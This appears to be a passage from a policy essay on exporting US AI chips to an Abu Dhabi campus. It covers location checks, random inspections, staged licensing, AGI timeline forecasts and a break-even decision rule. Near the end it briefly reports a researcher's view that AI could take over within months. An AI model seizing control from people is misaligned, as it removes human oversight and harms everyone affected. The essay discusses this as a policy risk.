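Companies could satisfy the act through inspections or their own statements instead of such signals, if the Commerce Department allows it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version that gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text supports the complaint that this is slow.

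A smuggler could defeat location checks by keeping the chips offline, although the missed checks would alert Washington. A thief might also extract a chip's secret key and put it in another device. The checks also wouldn't detect remote access, since a chip in Abu Dhabi reports the same location whether its customer is in Dubai or Beijing.

Inspectors can detect missing chips without any new technology. Suppose 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips have disappeared. An inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 300 are in place is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. If only 100 were missing, the inspector would have to check about 3,000 to have the same chance.

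These odds depend on inspectors arriving unannounced and checking the chips themselves. The bill that Rehman quotes calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't say they must be unannounced. An operator with a week's warning could borrow chips or install replicas. BIS also needs enough inspectors. According to Egan, its licensing work doubled in a decade while its staff still used computer systems from the early 2000s. The Commerce Department asked to raise BIS's budget from $171 million to $303 million for fiscal 2026, and the American Security Project urged Congress to approve something close to that. Even $303 million is less than 2 percent of the $20 billion estimated earlier for one year's chips for the UAE.

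A contract that guarantees American developers most of a site's computing time reduces their loss when chips are scarce. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced a similar arrangement for the Abu Dhabi campus in 2025. Reserving a smaller share for local users would also give the host less reason to take the rest. But an American customer might resell its share to someone it had barely checked, and the host could ignore the contract in a crisis.

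Expiring licenses let Washington punish a host that breaks its promises. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the threat of refusing future licenses Washington's strongest tool, but the threat works too slowly against a host that wants human-level AI immediately. Smaller deliveries would help, because a host that cheated after the first one would have fewer chips. The threat could also fail because American companies with money in the project would lobby Washington for renewal.

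### One gigawatt in Abu Dhabi

Suppose an American cloud company wants to build a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi with 500,000 chips. It would own 400,000 and an Emirati partner would own the other 100,000. The partner's chips would amount to 300,000 H100-equivalents, just under the generation-behind limit for 2027.

The American company would have much more trouble with a limit on its share. Its 400,000 chips are equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. The company would need the equivalent of about 17 million H100s in total for those to be 7 percent of its compute, which is as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. If four companies shared the site, each would need about 4.3 million, roughly what Google owned then. A project of this size would therefore have to include several of the largest American companies or wait until they had grown.

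A ban on unreleased models would shrink the project further, because the companies could not use its capacity for frontier research. At the rates in the Carnegie model, a gigawatt of capacity would need more than $20 billion a year in revenue, while OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. Customers in the region are unlikely to spend $20 billion a year soon. They might support 200 megawatts, which would need about $4 billion a year.

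A sensible version would start with 200 megawatts, or 100,000 chips, in Abu Dhabi and put the other 800 megawatts in the United States, Canada and Norway. Americans would run the Abu Dhabi site, every chip would respond to location checks, and BIS would inspect without warning. The companies would load only models already on sale. BIS would license the chips in batches of 20,000, checking each batch before approving the next.

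Dividing the project would cost the companies money. If the other 800 megawatts took a year longer to build than in Abu Dhabi, the loss would be more than $4 billion, based on the Carnegie estimate for a 100-megawatt American site. The national loss would be smaller during a chip shortage, because the chips would go to other data centers in the meantime. The companies could also use the 800 megawatts for research, which would help the American lead more than serving customers in the Gulf would.

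Washington would have to narrow the July 2026 rule, which lets eight American companies bring chips into the UAE indefinitely without a license. BIS could amend the rule, or the two governments could agree on new terms when G42's approval comes up for renewal in April 2027. The UAE would probably object, but no other supplier could fill even the 200-megawatt site with comparable chips.

These conditions would reduce smuggling, illegal renting and the number of chips within the host's reach. They would not protect a human-level model if its weights were on the site and the Emirati government wanted them. The companies would therefore have to agree to erase their models from the Abu Dhabi machines before AI reached that level, and to serve Gulf customers from American data centers instead. The chips left behind could still run any model with published weights.

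## How timing changes the decision

Erasing models from the Abu Dhabi machines before AI reaches human level works only if someone can predict when that will happen. In late 2026, forecasts ranged from 2027 to the second half of the century. Companies keep chips for three to six years, so chips shipped in 2027 could still be running when AI reaches human level if the early forecasts are right, but will have been scrapped long before then if the late ones are. Much of the disagreement about exports is therefore about when AI will reach human level. Washington can avoid relying on one forecast by approving chips in small batches.

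### When AI might reach human level

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that AI had already reached human level. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him telling reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. But Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", which is too vague to write an export rule around.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes testing for it by training an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in October he expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five earlier in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,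 prefers the term "powerful AI", which he describes as a country of geniuses in a data center. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving with more compute for another year or two.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separates two milestones: an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up, and an AI that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the first milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of that at somewhat under 50 percent, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) he writes that he would still be surprised if nothing close to such an AI existed by the end of 2028.

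The slowest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events). It asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

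| Forecaster | What would have to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | "Powerful AI" | Likely by about 2028 if scaling continues |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace a company's AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually everything intellectual | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
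| Superforecasters | AGI as the survey defined it | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI experts | AGI as the survey defined it | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The survey's dates are probably too late. The institute collected the answers in April and May 2026, months before METR reported how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The experts also predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, and METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. Company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, as the progress they expected within six months took six to 18. Applying the same correction to Hassabis's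 forecast would put AGI between 2028 and 2035, though a correction based on short forecasts may not hold for longer ones.

The earliest dates depend heavily on METR's study of one company. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that faster AI research isn't evidence that AI will soon master other fields, where the necessary data may be hard to collect. This is a good reason to doubt the 35 to 65 percent estimate but a weaker reason to worry less about exports, because an AI that excelled only at AI research could already make a lead grow much faster. Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic's extra compute for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. If so, a foreign site that actually adds compute is worth more than METR's figures suggest.

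Forecasts can also change faster than anyone can build. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* when AI could replace a leading company's software engineers, an easier milestone than replacing its researchers. Lifland's median was January 2030, and he gave a 10 percent chance that it would come after 2070. Three months later, he and his colleagues all expected the harder milestone in 2027.

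### Is the danger in exporting too quickly?

Just Security reported that some Trump administration officials disliked the speed of the 2025 Gulf deals, as well as their size and lenient conditions. Another official suggested that the most powerful AI training site could be in the UAE by 2029. So far construction has been much slower than that would require, with 4 percent of the UAE campus's planned capacity complete by December 2026.

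If the UAE received its reported 500,000 chips every year from 2027, it would have about 600,000 at the end of that year, 1.1 million a year later and all 2.5 million during 2031. This schedule is optimistic, because a data center approved in December 2026 would not open until around October 2028 if it took the 22 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for the UAE. Human-level AI will arrive while the campus is small if Lifland and colleagues are right, while it is filling with chips if Hassabis is right, and after operators have replaced every chip several times if the expert panel is right.

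American AI compute is also growing. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, cites an AI Futures Project estimate that it used about 15 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and would reach 50 by 2028. The full five-gigawatt campus would equal a third of the 2026 figure but only a tenth of the 2028 figure.

Slower delivery isn't always safer. A campus that fills gradually would be largest in the early 2030s, which may be when AI reaches human level. The danger depends on how many working chips are abroad then, who controls them, and whether Washington stopped deliveries early enough. The complaint about moving too fast applies more to the permissions than to the construction. The July 2026 rule gave eight American companies license-free access with no expiry date, although nobody knew whether human-level AI was two years away or twenty.

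### Four ways it could go

The effect of exports also depends on how quickly rivals catch up. Here a foreign site counts as large if it has more than 500,000 chips (about a gigawatt of power).

| | Rivals catch up slowly | Rivals catch up quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-level AI arrives before the sites are large** | Earlier exports hardly matter; further ones harm the lead unless control is very secure | Exports hardly matter |
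| **Human-level AI arrives after the sites are large** | Exports help if control holds and do the most harm if it fails | Exports help a little |

Suppose AI reaches human level early, in late 2027, when Abu Dhabi has 100,000 chips and China is two years behind. Under the middle assumptions used earlier, those chips could do the work of 200,000 people. Losing them would be a small loss compared with what American developers would have at home. Whether to send more chips is the harder decision. If American sites had no spare power, more chips in Abu Dhabi would add research capacity when it was most valuable, but that is also when the chips would be most valuable to anyone who took them.

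We can use the simple model of the gap between leader and follower to compare the two effects. In this example, which uses invented figures, a foreign site increases the leader's monthly advantage from compute by a tenth, but a leak from the site would double the rate at which rivals copy.

| Feedback from AI to AI research | Added to the lead after two years | Lost if there is a leak | Leak risk at which the site stops helping |
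|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.03) | 0.6 months | 5 months | 11% |
| Strong (0.12) | 1.6 months | 28 months | 6% |

Strong feedback makes the extra compute almost three times as valuable, but it increases the harm from a leak by an even larger factor, so the US government can accept only half as much risk of a leak.

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays its score of 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, two points above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. If AI reached human level early and Chinese developers were still that close, they would learn little from a model stolen in Abu Dhabi. Power would depend more on how many copies each country could run, and a few hundred thousand chips in the Gulf would hardly change those numbers. But the index compares publicly available models, so it doesn't show how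 far ahead developers' internal models are.

Rivals could also catch up through theft unrelated to exports. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps its weights.

**Late arrival, slow rivals.** Suppose instead that AI reaches human level in 2032, when the campus is full. If American companies had been short of power at home, the campus would have given them years of extra compute, and several million AI workers once AI reached human level. If the host seized the campus, the United States would face its worst loss. Washington would have had five years to stop chip deliveries, but a campus cut off from new chips keeps most of its computing power for about two years. Washington would therefore have to act well before AI reached human level, based on forecasts that can shift by years within a few months.

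If AI doesn't reach human level until the 2040s, China may by then make plenty of good chips and have models about as good as American ones. Refusing to sell would lose customers and goodwill without keeping AI from anyone. Exports would help a little through revenue and alliances. The chips shipped in 2027 would be long out of use, and losing one site would matter much less than if human-level AI came earlier.

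### A simple decision rule

A government could approve an export if

G > p × L

where

- G is the expected gain from added compute and stronger alliances;
- p is the probability of losing control of the chips or models;
- L is the cost of that loss.

The break-even probability is G ÷ L. If the risk of losing control is higher than that, the export isn't worth it.

Suppose Washington is considering a batch of 100,000 chips for Abu Dhabi. The dollar figures and probabilities here are invented. The batch would bring $6 billion in added compute and $2 billion in diplomatic benefits, so G is $8 billion. Losing control would cost $40 billion, including the chips, stolen models and delayed research. The break-even probability is 8 ÷ 40, or 20 percent. If officials thought the risk was 5 percent, the expected loss would be $2 billion and they should approve the batch.

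| Cost of losing control | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| $40 billion | 20% |
| $80 billion | 10% |
| $160 billion | 5% |
| $800 billion | 1% |
| $8 trillion | 0.1% |

Each time the cost doubles, the acceptable risk halves. At $8 trillion, officials would need to be 99.9 percent sure of keeping control, and nobody can estimate political risks that precisely.

The gain would also rise if AI reached human level. Suppose the gain tripled to $24 billion while the cost of losing control rose to $2 trillion. The decision would then depend on the chance that AI reaches human level while the chips are still in use.

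| Chance of human-level AI during the chips' life | Expected gain | Expected cost if control is lost | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $8 billion | $40 billion | 20% |
| 5% | $8.8 billion | $138 billion | 6% |
| 20% | $11.2 billion | $432 billion | 3% |
| 50% | $16 billion | $1,020 billion | 2% |

Two officials who both put the risk of losing control at 5 percent could therefore disagree about the batch. One who shared the expert panel's view might put the chance of human-level AI by 2032 at about 5 percent and narrowly approve, while one who believed Lifland and colleagues would put it above 50 percent and refuse. They could argue about the UAE's reliability without noticing that they disagree about when AI will reach human level.

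The table holds the risk of losing control constant, which makes exports look safer than they would be. A host has more reason to seize chips once they can do the work of millions of people, and China has more reason to steal the models on them.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts extra compute as a benefit, but faster AI development may itself be dangerous. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"* (2026) reports that Amodei sees the pace of AI as a sign that "we need to slow down". Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. If Amodei and Christiano are right, some of G should count as a harm. Stopping exports wouldn't necessarily slow development, though, because during a chip shortage most of the chips would go to other data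 centers.

The rule also omits harm to other countries. Emiratis could die in an attack on a data center near their homes, and a government could use its chips to watch its critics. Keeping nearly all compute in the United States could also hurt people elsewhere, because poorer countries would wait longer for useful AI. And if the United States gained a decisive advantage, other countries would have no guarantee that it would use that advantage well.

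Companies also weigh this decision differently from governments. A cloud company gets much of the gain from a data center in Abu Dhabi but would suffer only a small part of the harm if a rival government obtained a human-level model. Building there could therefore make sense for the company even when the country as a whole would lose.

An export that passes the test may still be a poor choice. Sending the same chips to Norway might bring nearly as much benefit with much less risk, or the United States might do better to wait.

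### The value of waiting

Waiting is most useful before a step that is hard to undo. Selling access from a data center in Texas is easy to stop, but delivered chips, stolen weights and shared know-how are hard or impossible to take back. Brookings also worries about dependence on the site itself, because a host country's leverage would be hard to remove once moving elsewhere became expensive for American companies.

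Suppose a large shipment would bring a net gain of $10 billion if human-level AI turned out to be distant, and a net loss of $20 billion if it turned out to be near. These figures are invented too. If the chance that it is near is 30 percent, shipping everything now is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = $1 billion.

That is positive, so the simple rule says to ship. But suppose Washington could find out within a year which case it was in, and the delay would reduce the gain from $10 billion to $8 billion. It would then ship only if human-level AI was distant, so waiting would be worth

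0.7 × 8 = $5.6 billion.

Washington could also send a fifth of the chips now and decide on the rest in a year. That would be worth $4.7 billion, a little less than waiting, but the partner would already have some chips and a reason to stay. The staged plan would be better if waiting carried more than about a 16 percent chance of losing the partner altogether.

A year won't give such a clear answer, so these figures exaggerate the benefit of delay. Still, Mowshowitz argues that a plan for AI is bad if it works only when superintelligence arrives in 2027, or only when it doesn't. An irrevocable approval and a permanent ban both fail that test. Amodei similarly describes chip export controls as one of the policies that "preserve optionality" while governments find out what AI will do.

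### How staged approval could work

Washington can stage chip deliveries even after approving a building. At 500,000 chips a year, quarterly batches would contain 125,000 each, and officials would have a chance to stop deliveries every three months. BIS would first have to narrow the July 2026 rule, because G42's April 2027 deadline doesn't apply to American companies' chips.

Each batch could depend on what inspectors found since the last one and on how quickly AI was automating AI research. Developers already publish rough measures of this, such as the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its models lead. If the share passed an agreed level, deliveries would pause until both governments reviewed the terms. Developers would have reason to underreport the share, so an outside evaluator such as METR would have to check their figures.

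Just Security also suggests letting later batches go ahead only if American companies have built as much at home. It warns that easy access to the Gulf could make companies less eager to press for faster permits in the United States. This condition would give them a reason to keep pressing, but it could also penalize the UAE if a vote in Virginia blocked construction.

Moving capability in stages works only if problems become visible in time. Inspectors can detect missing chips, but a careful spy who copies a model's weights may leave no sign. A host that planned to seize the campus would behave well until the last large delivery. Each stage also leaves companies with money at risk, and they will press for the next one. A pause that takes effect automatically unless officials renew the approval would be harder to lobby away than one they had to impose.

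### What waiting costs

Delay has drawbacks even if the partner is willing to wait. If American companies really are short of power, delaying the Abu Dhabi site by a year would deprive them of a year of its compute, possibly when compute matters most. Gulf funds could also invest less in American projects. Just Security warns that if the Gulf states thought Washington was breaking its promises, they could freeze payments or turn back to Chinese suppliers.

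Huawei could supply enough chips for a small country but not for a campus the size of Abu Dhabi's, so Washington should decide on small orders quickly and can take longer over large ones. A small country that bought from Huawei could switch back to American chips when its Huawei chips wore out, but by then its engineers and officials might be used to working with Chinese companies.

Washington will lose more by holding back large shipments if Huawei solves its memory shortage or if American companies end up with more chips than they can power. Neither is likely before about 2028. Until then Washington can wait and lose little, and Amodei and Lifland's group expect AI to reach or pass human level in those same years.
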